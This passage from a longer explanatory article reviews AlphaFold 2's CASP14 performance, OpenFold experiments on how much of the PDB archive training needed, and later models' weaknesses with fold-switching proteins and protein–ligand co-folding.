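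Those data included sequences as well as structures. Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold 2 on the 2020 targets without some of the sequence databases. Removing the Big Fantastic Database lowered the average score by 0.4 GDT points, and removing MGnify, another collection of environmental sequences, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, mostly because the predictions for a few proteins were far worse. Accuracy fell substantially when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and improved little beyond 100. ORF8's alignment had a few dozen sequences, which was close to the lower threshold.

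### The results of CASP14

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS in the fourteenth round, CASP14, was 92.4 overall and 87 on free-modeling targets. The first AlphaFold had scored 68.5 and 58.9 two years earlier, according to Bouatta and colleagues. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected free-modeling scores to take about five years to reach 85.

AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. Jumper and colleagues calculated all four figures after leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein.

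David Baker's group came second. Assessors again added up how far each group was above the average, and AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 to the Baker group's 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the two by average TM-score:

| Type of target | Number | AlphaFold 2 | Baker group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy template-based | 22 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Hard template-based | 28 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
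| Borderline | 14 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Free modeling | 23 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All | 87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

AlphaFold 2 and the Baker group both did worst on free modeling targets, but AlphaFold 2 did as well on them as the Baker group did on easy targets with templates. Lupas and colleagues found that on the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2's models usually scored above 80 on GDT_TS and the second-best models below 60.

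AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of the roughly 100 targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, whose shape can depend on partners that were missing from the input. The other two were NMR structures. Bouatta and colleagues suggest that NMR structures may be less accurate, or that AlphaFold 2 really predicts how proteins look in crystals, since most of its training data came from crystallography.

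A hundred targets is a small sample, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the program on structures the PDB released after the training cutoff. For 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. Whole chains are harder to predict than the single domains that CASP scores, because the program must also position the domains correctly relative to one another.

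### Predictions that helped experimenters

Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors at CASP14, had their own reason to believe the results. For almost a decade they had been unable to solve the structure of a membrane receptor from a heat-loving microbe, despite good X-ray data. To compute an electron density map, crystallographers need both the strength of the scattered X-rays and their phases, which describe how the waves line up, but a detector records only the strength. They can estimate the phases from a model of a similar structure, a technique called molecular replacement, but the model has to be very close to the real structure.

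In August 2020 the assessors still knew DeepMind's entry only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas and colleagues offered their receptor as a target because nobody had solved its structure yet, so no group could have seen it. They readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model, which scored around 80 on GDT_TS. The next best models scored around 55 and had the right overall fold, but too many local errors to help solve the structure.

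Airlie McCoy and colleagues later used AlphaFold 2's models to solve 31 of 34 CASP14 targets by molecular replacement, according to *Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp*. An AlphaFold 2 model also worked for the enzyme in that paper's title, after models based on the enzyme's relatives had failed.

Some predictions also improved on the experimental structure. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes how researchers reanalyzed the NMR data for a CASP14 target, T1029, using the prediction as a guide. The revised structure did better than the original on several independent quality checks. For T1027, a very flexible target, however, the experimental structure fitted the data better than AlphaFold 2's prediction did. In *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, Cragnolini,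 Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021) adjusted the most accurate models to fit the microscope maps of seven targets. In some regions, the adjusted models matched the maps better than the experimental structures did.

These cases are stronger evidence than a high score against a reference structure, because the raw data came from the real protein and AlphaFold 2's models helped researchers interpret that data.

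### What AlphaFold 2 outperformed

According to *Starting at Go*, the field turned from purely physical methods to statistical ones around 2010. By CASP14 in 2020, the leading groups, AlphaFold 2's main rivals, used hybrids of neural networks and folding programs such as Rosetta. AlphaFold 2 beat these hybrids in a direct blind test.

AlphaFold 2's advantage over pure physics is even larger, though the comparison is less direct. The Anton simulations had folded only fast-folding proteins of up to 80 residues. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the domains and their packing in a 2,180-residue chain with no relatives of known structure. It predicts a typical protein of 384 residues in about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the database searches and final adjustment.

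AlphaFold 2 predicts only a protein's final shape. It does not calculate how fast the protein folds, which parts form first or how stable the result is, so it is not an alternative to the simulations and theories used to study those questions.

Jumper and colleagues say they trained AlphaFold 2 to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. It does not explicitly search for the state of lowest free energy. It can therefore predict the structures of proteins that fold only around a heme, the iron-containing group that gives blood its color, although the input doesn't mention the heme. A physical simulation that left out the heme would simulate the wrong system. This is a practical advantage for AlphaFold 2, but it also means that a correct prediction doesn't come from calculating the forces on the chain.

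Lupas and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 2 could predict the native structure of most proteins that have one, if it has access to the sequence and structure databases. They added that a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, moves and recognizes its partners, all of which were outside the program's scope. Bouatta and colleagues compared the program to a powerful new experimental technique for determining structures, which is apt because an X-ray structure doesn't explain how a protein folds either.

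### The AlphaFold Database and the Nobel Prize

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code. It also opened the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which helps run the Protein Data Bank (PDB) in Europe. The database started with about 350,000 predictions, twice the number of structures in the PDB, and covered the vast majority of human proteins. A year later it had more than 200 million predictions, covering almost every protein in UniProt.

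By September 2026 the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered over 260 million predicted structures, according to EMBL-EBI, or about a thousand for every experimental structure in the PDB. That month's additions included thousands of predicted structures of viral proteins bound in pairs. Users can download the predictions for free, with a confidence score for each residue. The database remains separate from the PDB.

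John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. David Baker, whose group had come second at CASP14, received the other half for designing new proteins by computer.

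## 2022 to 2026: how much of the archive was needed

DeepMind published the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not the code or alignments for training it, so outsiders could not test how well it would have done with fewer structures. Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt it as OpenFold, a program with the same design that anyone can train. They trained it repeatedly on different parts of the archive.

### Random samples of the archive

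The OpenFold team first trained their model on the complete set of about 132,000 unique protein chains from the PDB, plus predicted structures for self-distillation. They tested it on nearly 200 proteins from CAMEO, a service that continually checks prediction programs against new experimental structures. OpenFold averaged 0.911 on lDDT-Cα and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.913, so experiments on OpenFold are good evidence about AlphaFold 2.

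Full training took about 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time, but OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 hours, which made many short runs practical. The team drew random samples of 1,000 to 17,000 chains and trained a new network on each for at least 7,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. They left out self-distillation because it used structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, which had learned from the whole archive.

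With all 132,000 chains, the network peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the set, it passed 0.81 within 7,000 steps, and with 1,000 it still reached 0.64.

So few chains can be enough partly because each contains many examples. The average chain is 265 residues long, according to *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023), which describes the public alignments used to train OpenFold. A chain of that length has about 35,000 pairs of residues, so 1,000 such chains have about 35 million.

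Ahdritz and colleagues point out that 0.64 is higher than the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13, and conclude that the new design needs only a hundredth as much data. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different proteins, and CASP targets tend to be harder. For example, *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 2 averages 0.89 on a set of CAMEO proteins and 0.86 on CASP14 targets. The factor of 100 also assumes that the first AlphaFold trained on more than 100,000 chains, but Senior and colleagues reported 29,427 domains, which would make the factor about 30.

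The short runs do not show how a small sample would do with full training. In 7,000 steps of about 130 examples each, a network trained on 10,000 chains is given each chain about 90 times, compared with about seven times for a network trained on 132,000. Full training uses 10 million examples or more, so a network trained on 10,000 chains would be given each one about 1,000 times and might begin to memorize them. The later stages of training also matter. In a separate test, 15 networks trained on PDB structures for 10,000 steps typically scored 0.87, while the finished network scored 0.91. The 15 networks differed only in their random starting conditions, but their scores ranged from 0.848 to 0.881, so a difference of 0.02 between two single runs could be chance.

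The score is also only one measure of success, and it ignores side chains. *AgentFold* (2026), a study of AI agents that redesign folding programs, started with a small network trained on 1,000 PDB chains. It reports that this network scored 0.644 on backbone lDDT but only 0.232 on the all-atom version. Ahdritz and colleagues also report that their briefly trained networks had not learned less common structural elements, such as rare types of helix, or the approximate energy function that other researchers have found in the fully trained AlphaFold 2.

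### Removing whole kinds of fold

A random sample of the archive still includes most common kinds of protein, so to test the effect of variety, the team used CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape. CATH first groups domains into classes, mainly by whether they consist of helices, sheets or both. It then divides each class into architectures by how those pieces are arranged in space, and each architecture into topologies by the order in which the chain connects them. The domains in the training set covered four classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies.

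The team withheld 100 topologies for testing and trained networks on all the others or on a fraction of them. They did the same with five architectures. For classes, they trained one network on mostly helical domains and another on domains made mostly of sheets, then tested both on domains that contain helices and sheets. None of these networks used templates. Because each experiment had its own test proteins, the team also scored every network on the CAMEO set:

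| Training set | Mean lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|
| All topologies except the 100 withheld | 0.806 |
| 50% of topologies | 0.786 |
| 10% of topologies | 0.678 |
| 5% of topologies | 0.567 |
| All architectures except the five withheld | 0.795 |
| 50% of architectures | 0.763 |
| 10% of architectures | 0.627 |
| 5% of architectures (only one) | 0.586 |
| Mostly helical domains | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheet domains | 0.713 |

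Variety mattered more than the number of chains. The sheet-trained network learned from 21,100 chains and scored 0.71, while a network trained on 10,000 random chains scored 0.81. Training on about 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies also produced a worse network than training on 5,000 chains drawn at random.

Even so, the networks were surprisingly accurate on shapes they had rarely or never seen. Both single-class networks scored above 0.7 on domains that mix helices and sheets. Their training sets did include a few examples of the missing structure, since a "mostly helical" domain can contain a short sheet. Each network's mistakes reflected its training, as one would expect. The helix-trained network predicted the helices of a rice protein accurately but failed to form proper sheets in a human protein, putting a small helix there instead. The sheet-trained network did reasonably well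 on the human protein but misaligned the rice protein's helices and added a sheet that does not exist.

Ahdritz and colleagues infer that OpenFold learns mainly from local patterns, such as how a short stretch of the alignment corresponds to a piece of structure, and less from the overall shapes of proteins. This would explain why dropping half the topologies lowered the score by only 0.02. The remaining half still contains most of the local patterns, whereas a set of purely helical proteins has almost no examples of how strands pair up.

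These results support the general argument for variety, but they cast some doubt on the claim that AlphaFold depended on structural genomics. If a network loses so little accuracy when trained without half of all topologies, AlphaFold 2 could probably have done without the structures from any one program. This is an inference, because the team did not remove those structures specifically.

### The sequences behind the small samples

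Even the network trained on 1,000 structures had far more data than the structures themselves. Every chain came with alignments drawn from the databases AlphaFold 2 uses, which hold billions of sequences. Ahdritz and colleagues also computed alignments for 16 million clusters of related sequences, and the median alignment contained 262 sequences. At that rate, 1,000 chains would bring in about a quarter of a million sequences. The network also received an alignment for every protein it was tested on.

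Alignments alone can reveal contacts, so OpenFold mainly had to learn to turn that evidence into coordinates, which is easier than learning to predict a shape from one sequence. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this, and say nobody has shown that the design works for problems without coevolution. They ran their experiments partly to see whether the design might suit molecules with few known structures, such as RNA, for which they counted only 1,664 in the PDB.

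Meta's ESMFold predicts protein structures without alignments. It uses a protein language model, a neural network trained to restore hidden residues in single sequences, much as AlphaFold 2 was trained to restore them in alignments. ESMFold passes the model's activations for a sequence to a folding network that is similar to AlphaFold 2's and was trained on known structures.

Wang and colleagues compared the two programs on 183 CAMEO proteins and 70 CASP14 targets. The average GDT_TS scores were:

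| Test set | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| CASP14 | 78.3 | 62.2 |

ESMFold nearly matched AlphaFold 2 on ordinary new structures but did much worse on difficult targets. Programs based on language models also did significantly worse on hard targets at CASP in 2022, according to Ahdritz and colleagues. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that these programs have an advantage with proteins that have few relatives, but the *OpenProteinSet* paper describes them as only slightly less sensitive to a lack of relatives, and only in some cases.

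ESMFold still depends on a huge number of sequences, but they influence the language model's weights during training instead of appearing in its input. *Protein Structure Prediction* explains that this moves much of the computing from the search for related sequences to the earlier training. ESMFold2, which the nonprofit research organization Biohub (2026) released in May, uses a language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. It can work from a single sequence, but Biohub's technical description, *ESMFold2*, says that adding an alignment improves accuracy on difficult targets. Neither program shows that a few thousand structures would be enough without this evolutionary data.

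### Training on predicted structures

Newer programs also train on predicted structures, and use far more of them than AlphaFold 2's self-distillation did. Wang and colleagues, at Apple, built SimpleFold without alignments, a pair table or triangle updates. It gets its sequence information from ESMFold's language model. Because SimpleFold lacks AlphaFold 2's built-in symmetry, they rotated the training structures at random so that it would learn the symmetry from the data.

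The SimpleFold paper reports training one version of the model on four sets of data. The smallest set contained only about 160,000 PDB structures, and the others added predicted structures, up to about 8.6 million. Accuracy on the CAMEO proteins tended to rise with each addition. The largest SimpleFold model averaged 63.9 on the CASP14 targets, slightly above ESMFold but far below AlphaFold 2. The predicted structures partly made up for SimpleFold's simpler design, whereas the geometry built into AlphaFold 2 had let it learn from less data.

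*SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an even larger training set from ByteDance, with 180,540 experimental examples and about 26.4 million predicted structures, most of them from sequences in MGnify. Training draws equally from the two sources, so on average it uses each experimental example about 146 times as often as each predicted structure.

The team tested what the predicted structures of single chains contributed by continuing to train a partly trained network with and without them. Without them, accuracy on single chains fell immediately and significantly, while the effect on the interfaces between molecules was smaller in the short term. The predictions were therefore useful at that stage, but the test does not show how well a network trained without them from the start would have done. Removing them also changed the balance of the remaining examples, which may explain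 part of the drop in accuracy.

The finished SeedFold scored 0.889 on single proteins, using the all-atom version of lDDT. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, scored 0.88. SeedFold also had a larger network, so the small gain doesn't show how much the extra data helped.

Predicted structures depend on the archive. AlphaFold 2 learned from experimental structures before it produced the predictions used to train SeedFold, and it made those predictions from sequence alignments. A second network can learn from such predictions what AlphaFold 2 extracted from the sequence databases, even if its own input is only a single sequence. The predictions therefore reduce how many experimental structures the second network needs, but they could not have replaced those that AlphaFold 2 learned from.

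They also have their own biases. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied programs that take a protein backbone and propose a sequence that would fold into it, the reverse of structure prediction. They trained four such programs on PDB structures and then on AlphaFold's predictions for matching proteins. The two sets of structures differed by only about 0.2 Å on average. The team then tested every program on experimental backbones and counted how many of the original residues it recovered.

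Programs trained on PDB structures recovered 34% to 44% of residues, while those trained on predictions recovered 17% to 28%. The program that did best with real structures had the largest drop, from 44% to 17%. Tan and colleagues found that the predicted structures were too regular, with bond lengths and backbone angles that varied less than in the PDB. The programs had apparently learned to rely on regularities that real structures lack. Structure prediction may be less sensitive to such small differences, but the result shows that a set of predictions can be poor training data even when each one is nearly correct.

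### Could it have worked earlier?

If 10,000 structures were nearly enough, the archive might have been large enough long before AlphaFold 2. This is only an inference, because Ahdritz and colleagues used modern sequence databases in all their experiments.

The archive probably passed 10,000 entries in 1999, but many were near-copies. If the sevenfold redundancy that researchers found in 1992 had persisted, the archive would have needed 70,000 entries to provide 10,000 distinct sequences, which it reached around 2010. A sample comparable to OpenFold's therefore became available sometime between 1999 and about 2010.

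In 1999 the other requirements were further away:

- **Sequences.** Researchers had too few to use coevolution methods on real protein families. AlphaFold 2 can manage with about 30 per protein, so it might have worked for a few large families, but most proteins had to wait for the cheaper sequencing of about 2010.
- **Computing power.** OpenFold's first 1,500 hours of training used modern graphics processors. If a processor in 1999 was 1,000 times slower, which is a generous assumption, the same work would have taken one of them about 170 years. Some of the tables that the full program builds during training also take up 12 gigabytes each.
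- **Architecture.** Deep learning did not reach contact prediction at CASP until 2012, and the attention-based design that AlphaFold 2 adapted dates from 2017.

By about 2010 there were probably enough structures and, for many protein families, enough sequences, but the computing power and the network design were still missing. This suggests that having too few structures did not delay AlphaFold 2 during the 2010s. A better test would be to train OpenFold only on structures and sequences that were public by a given year, such as 1999 or 2010.

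The counterfactual also assumes that someone would have known what to build. DeepMind's designers had the results of many earlier programs and could test their ideas on thousands of structures left out of the network's training. With only 10,000 structures in existence, setting each one aside for testing would have hurt training more.

### What the rest of the archive added

Training on the complete set instead of 10,000 random chains raised the average score only slightly in the short runs. The larger set probably matters more for unusual proteins, which have little effect on an average. OpenFold learned ordinary helices first, then sheets, then less common elements, roughly in order of frequency. An element found in one chain in 1,000 would appear in about 10 chains of the small sample and 132 of the full set. Nobody has yet trained the small-sample networks long enough to show whether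 they can learn such an element from 10 examples.

The full archive also made a varied sample possible. OpenFold's 10,000 chains were drawn at random from about five decades of work, whereas the first 10,000 entries reflected what early crystallographers could crystallize and wanted to study. At the archive's average replacement cost, 10,000 structures would cost about $1 billion, roughly a twentieth of the cost of the whole archive in 2023. But to save the difference, planners would have had to choose a representative set before anyone knew the range of protein shapes.

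For single chains, more structures of the same kind may now add little. In the opinion piece *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem*, Wych, who has worked on protein simulation, expects even drug companies' private collections to make little difference. Most structures in the PDB come from frozen crystals, and Wych argues that the real shortage is of data on how proteins move at body temperature. OpenFold's results fit this view for single chains, but they are weak evidence about the drug companies' data, because much of that data concerns proteins with small molecules attached, and Ahdritz and colleagues did not test OpenFold on those.

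## 2021 to 2026: where predictions fail

OpenFold did well on kinds of fold its developers had withheld from training, but every test protein came with an alignment of related sequences, and the task was always to predict one shape for one chain. Programs in the AlphaFold family are much less reliable when a protein has two different shapes, or when it binds an antibody or a drug. In these cases the PDB has few similar examples, related sequences provide little useful information, or both problems occur.

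### CASP after AlphaFold 2

Predictions for single proteins have little room left to improve. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* that predictors did not miss the fold of any target at CASP16 in 2024. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report that the best models improved slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024. They think most models are now as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. The best model scored below 90 on GDT_TS for 21 targets, 18 of which came from proteins of 500 residues or more.

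Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly in 2022, when groups began to use AlphaFold for them. Proteins that have interacted for millions of years often have correlated mutations where they touch, as do the touching parts of a single chain, but an antibody and its target have no such shared history. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* rates more than 30% of the complexes as highly challenging, especially those with antibodies, and reports that each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of the highly challenging ones.

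In 2024, deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and both did very badly without a related structure to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the PDB has too few RNA structures for training. Deep learning did beat traditional methods at placing drug-like molecules in proteins, but the targets were fairly easy and the results often fell short of experimental accuracy.

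CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a "performance plateau" and says the organizers chose the 2026 categories to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning has yet to succeed. The first results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among their models. The rankings do not show how accurate the winning models were or whether the plateau has ended.

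### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two folds as part of their normal function. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) estimates that perhaps 4–5% of all proteins do this. One example is RfaH, which helps bacteria turn on certain genes. One of its two domains is a bundle of helices that refolds into a sheet once RfaH binds a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that copies it into RNA.

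*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 on 92 fold-switching proteins. OpenFold's training set contains both shapes of all 92, so AlphaFold 2 probably trained on them too. Across more than 280,000 predictions, many with altered alignments that might bring out a second shape, the team recovered both shapes for only 32 proteins, or 35%. The team then made a similar number of predictions for seven proteins whose alternative shapes were not in the training data, and predicted the alternative shape correctly for one.

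One of the failed predictions was for the human protein BCCIPα. Its sequence is 80% identical to that of a related protein, BCCIPβ, but its measured structure is completely different. The programs kept giving BCCIPα the structure of BCCIPβ. However, experimenters measured BCCIPα while it was bound to a partner, and it may look more like the prediction when it is alone.

The team also investigated where the successful predictions came from. A fast version of AlphaFold 2, run on RfaH for a single pass, predicted the sheet form. On later passes, which also use the structure predicted on the previous pass, it predicted helices for the domain. The program draws a new sample of the alignment on each pass, so the team ran each sample separately for a single pass. Every sample produced a sheet, which means the helices did not come from the alignments.

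They then gave the network only the sequence of the switching domain, without any related sequences. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, but in the laboratory the isolated domain folds into a sheet. This is strong evidence that the network had memorized the helices this sequence forms in the PDB structure of the whole RfaH protein.

Bryant and Noé (2024) designed a training set that made such memorization impossible. In *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, they grouped the PDB's single-chain structures by shape and looked for identical sequences that appeared in more than one group. They trained CFold, a network much like AlphaFold 2, on one shape of each such protein and kept the others for testing. For each protein, they made about 100 predictions from different samples of its alignment. For 81 of 155 withheld shapes (52%), at least one prediction had a TM-score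 above 0.8.

CFold's success depended mostly on how much the two shapes differed. It predicted 57% of the withheld shapes (78 of 138) when the difference was 0.2 to 0.4 in TM-score, which leaves only three successes among the 17 larger changes. This is good evidence that the design can predict moderately different shapes without training on them, although CFold's confidence scores did not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Most of the test cases were domains that rearranged internally or swung on a hinge, and only one was a fold switch.

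*AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) therefore tested CFold on eight fold-switching proteins. CFold's training set included the main shape of all eight but the alternative shape of only one. CFold predicted every shape it had trained on. It also predicted one of the seven shapes it had not trained on, but that prediction would have failed Bryant and Noé's stricter test. AlphaFold 2, which probably trained on all these shapes, predicts both shapes for seven of the eight proteins.

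AlphaFold 2 might have done better than CFold because it learned more general principles from its larger training set. Schafer and Porter doubt this, because OpenFold did nearly as well when trained on 10,000 chains as on the full set, and CFold had more than 50,000. But OpenFold's average score is weak evidence of how it handles rare cases like fold switchers. Schafer and Porter agree that the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these alternative shapes, which would take a lot of computing.

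Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue instead that AlphaFold 2 infers the second shape from coevolution. They split alignments into clusters of similar sequences and found 12 clusters that often led AlphaFold 2 to a correct shape of RfaH or of another switching protein, Mad2. When they shuffled the columns of these clusters, which should destroy any coevolution, AlphaFold 2 succeeded less often. Lee and Porter gave the same 12 clusters to CFold and made 1,200 predictions, none of which matched experiment. Both findings could be right if the clusters contain a weak signal that only helps a network already trained on the shape.

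The alignments often contain evidence of the second fold. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a method that detected coevolution specific to each fold in 56 of the 92 proteins, but AlphaFold 2 still missed one of the folds in 35 of those. Porter is an author of all three critical studies, but Bryant and Noé independently reached a compatible result.

### Drugs in ruined pockets

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in 2024 to predict how proteins bind DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand. AlphaFold 3 relies less on alignments than AlphaFold 2 and replaces the structure module with a diffusion network, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness step by step. The network works with any kind of atom, so DeepMind could train AlphaFold 3 on nearly everything in the PDB. Programs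 that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together are called co-folding models.

On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier program that was not told where the binding pocket was. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, get such results because they have learned the physics of binding. They used CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged side chains in the enzyme hold it in place.

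The researchers replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, and finally with residues as unlike the originals as possible. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in each pocket.

| Pocket | What the four models predicted | Chance that ATP is bound in simulation |
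|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | ATP in the correct position | 61% |
| All glycine | ATP in the same position, with small shifts | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | Two models kept ATP wholly inside, and two moved it but still favored the pocket | 0% |
| Dissimilar residues | ATP still in the pocket, in much the same position | 0% |

The glycine result is weaker evidence of failure than the phenylalanine result. With glycine, ATP can still touch the backbone, nothing blocks its way in, and the simulations show it bound much of the time. The phenylalanine side chains fill the space that ATP would occupy, and several of the predictions had overlapping atoms.

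All four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test with MEK1, an enzyme bound to an inhibitor that was not in the training data. Three of the four models still placed the inhibitor almost exactly where it had been. The team also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after the team disrupted the pocket.

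The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers replaced ATP's phosphates with groups carrying three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket. Masters and colleagues suggest that the mutations have so little effect because, as with the first AlphaFold, searching with the mutated sequence finds the same related sequences, and here the same templates too. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* describes a similar problem in proteins without ligands, whose predicted shapes changed too little after deliberately disruptive mutations.

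### Accuracy and similarity to known structures

A ruined pocket is an artificial test, and drug designers care more about real pockets and new molecules. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after September 30, 2021, the training cutoff for the four programs they tested: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix.

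For each structure, they found the closest match in the training data. They calculated similarity by multiplying how much of the pocket the two structures share by how well their ligands overlap in shape and chemistry. If the pockets match by 80% and the ligands by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction counts as a success if the ligand is within 2 Å of its measured position and its distances to the surrounding protein atoms are accurate.

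All four programs succeeded much more often when the training data contained something similar. In unfamiliar cases, they usually found the right pocket but put the ligand in the wrong position. This weakness was hard to see in older tests. AlphaFold 3 had scored 81% on the PoseBusters set, but 87% of the complexes in that set have a similarity to the training data above 50.

Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training structure and adjusting it slightly, the same approach as the template modeling of the 1990s. In the more familiar cases this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3, which suggests that much of what co-folding models do there is copying.

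The unfamiliar complexes are not physically harder. Docking programs fit a ligand into a fixed protein structure using a physics-based score. Given the measured shape of the protein with its ligand bound, they worked about equally well at every level of similarity. In practice, nobody has that shape in advance. Given AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins instead, the docking programs also did worse on the unfamiliar cases.

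Some later evidence is more favorable. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three co-folding models on new ligands of one viral protein. The models placed the ligand's center within 2.5 Å of the correct position in 90% to 92% of 489 structures, compared with 80% for a docking program, and could reproduce the positions of ligands unlike those in their training data. But a ligand can be centered correctly and still face the wrong way, and results from one protein are weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar pockets.

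In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold 3, and reported that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the group in Runs N' Poses least similar to the training data. Dubach, a blogger, gives the success rates as 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3. On 334 antibody complexes unlike the training data, IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3. Accuracy on unfamiliar cases can therefore improve, though IsoDDE still fails on about half of the hardest ones.

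The company has not released the model, and its 27-page technical report left outside scientists guessing how to achieve similar results, according to Scientific American. In the August 2026 essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Couteiral points out that outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from private data. If the gain came mainly from data, IsoDDE may have succeeded because its training set had fewer gaps.

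### Too little data, coevolution or physics

Škrinjar and colleagues think scarce data are a large part of the problem. The programs did better on ligands with more than 100 close analogs in the training data, such as relatives of the amino acids and nucleotides that occur throughout the PDB. Most drug-like molecules appear in only a few structures. Couteiral notes that proteins use about 20 kinds of amino acid, while there may be 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, so no archive could contain a close match for all of them.

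Training on more structures of the usual kind may not improve predictions much. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of PDB entries (over 25,000) than its predecessor, Boltz-1. As a result, more test cases had a close match in the training data, but for a given similarity to that data, Boltz-2 was no more accurate than Boltz-1. The new structures helped with similar molecules but had no clear effect on others.

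Couteiral accepts that data and computing power matter but argues that the root cause of these failures is reliance on coevolution. The coevolutionary signal is strongest within a single protein and nearly as strong between proteins that have long worked together. It is much weaker between proteins and DNA, and practically absent between proteins and drugs. Predictions get worse in the same order. This pattern also explains why antibodies are difficult to predict even though they are proteins.

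Coevolution does not fully explain when predictions succeed or fail. AlphaFold 2 misses a protein's second fold even when the alignment contains evidence for it. It also does well on proteins designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary history. Couteiral argues that designers choose simple, stable folds, so the network needs little searching and can rely on what it has learned about which structures are stable. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on varied alignments but Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not, and that all three still have trouble with new binding positions.

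Masters and colleagues want developers to build more physics into the models. One version of Boltz-1 already uses physical rules to steer the atoms during diffusion. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this removed most of the overlapping atoms and other impossible geometry but did not improve the placement of unfamiliar ligands. Physics helps more when it guides the search. At CASP16, one group combined physics-based docking with many runs of AlphaFold and had impressive results on antibody complexes, though it scored poorly on three of the eight targets. The best group in the RNA category also combined deep learning with a traditional method.

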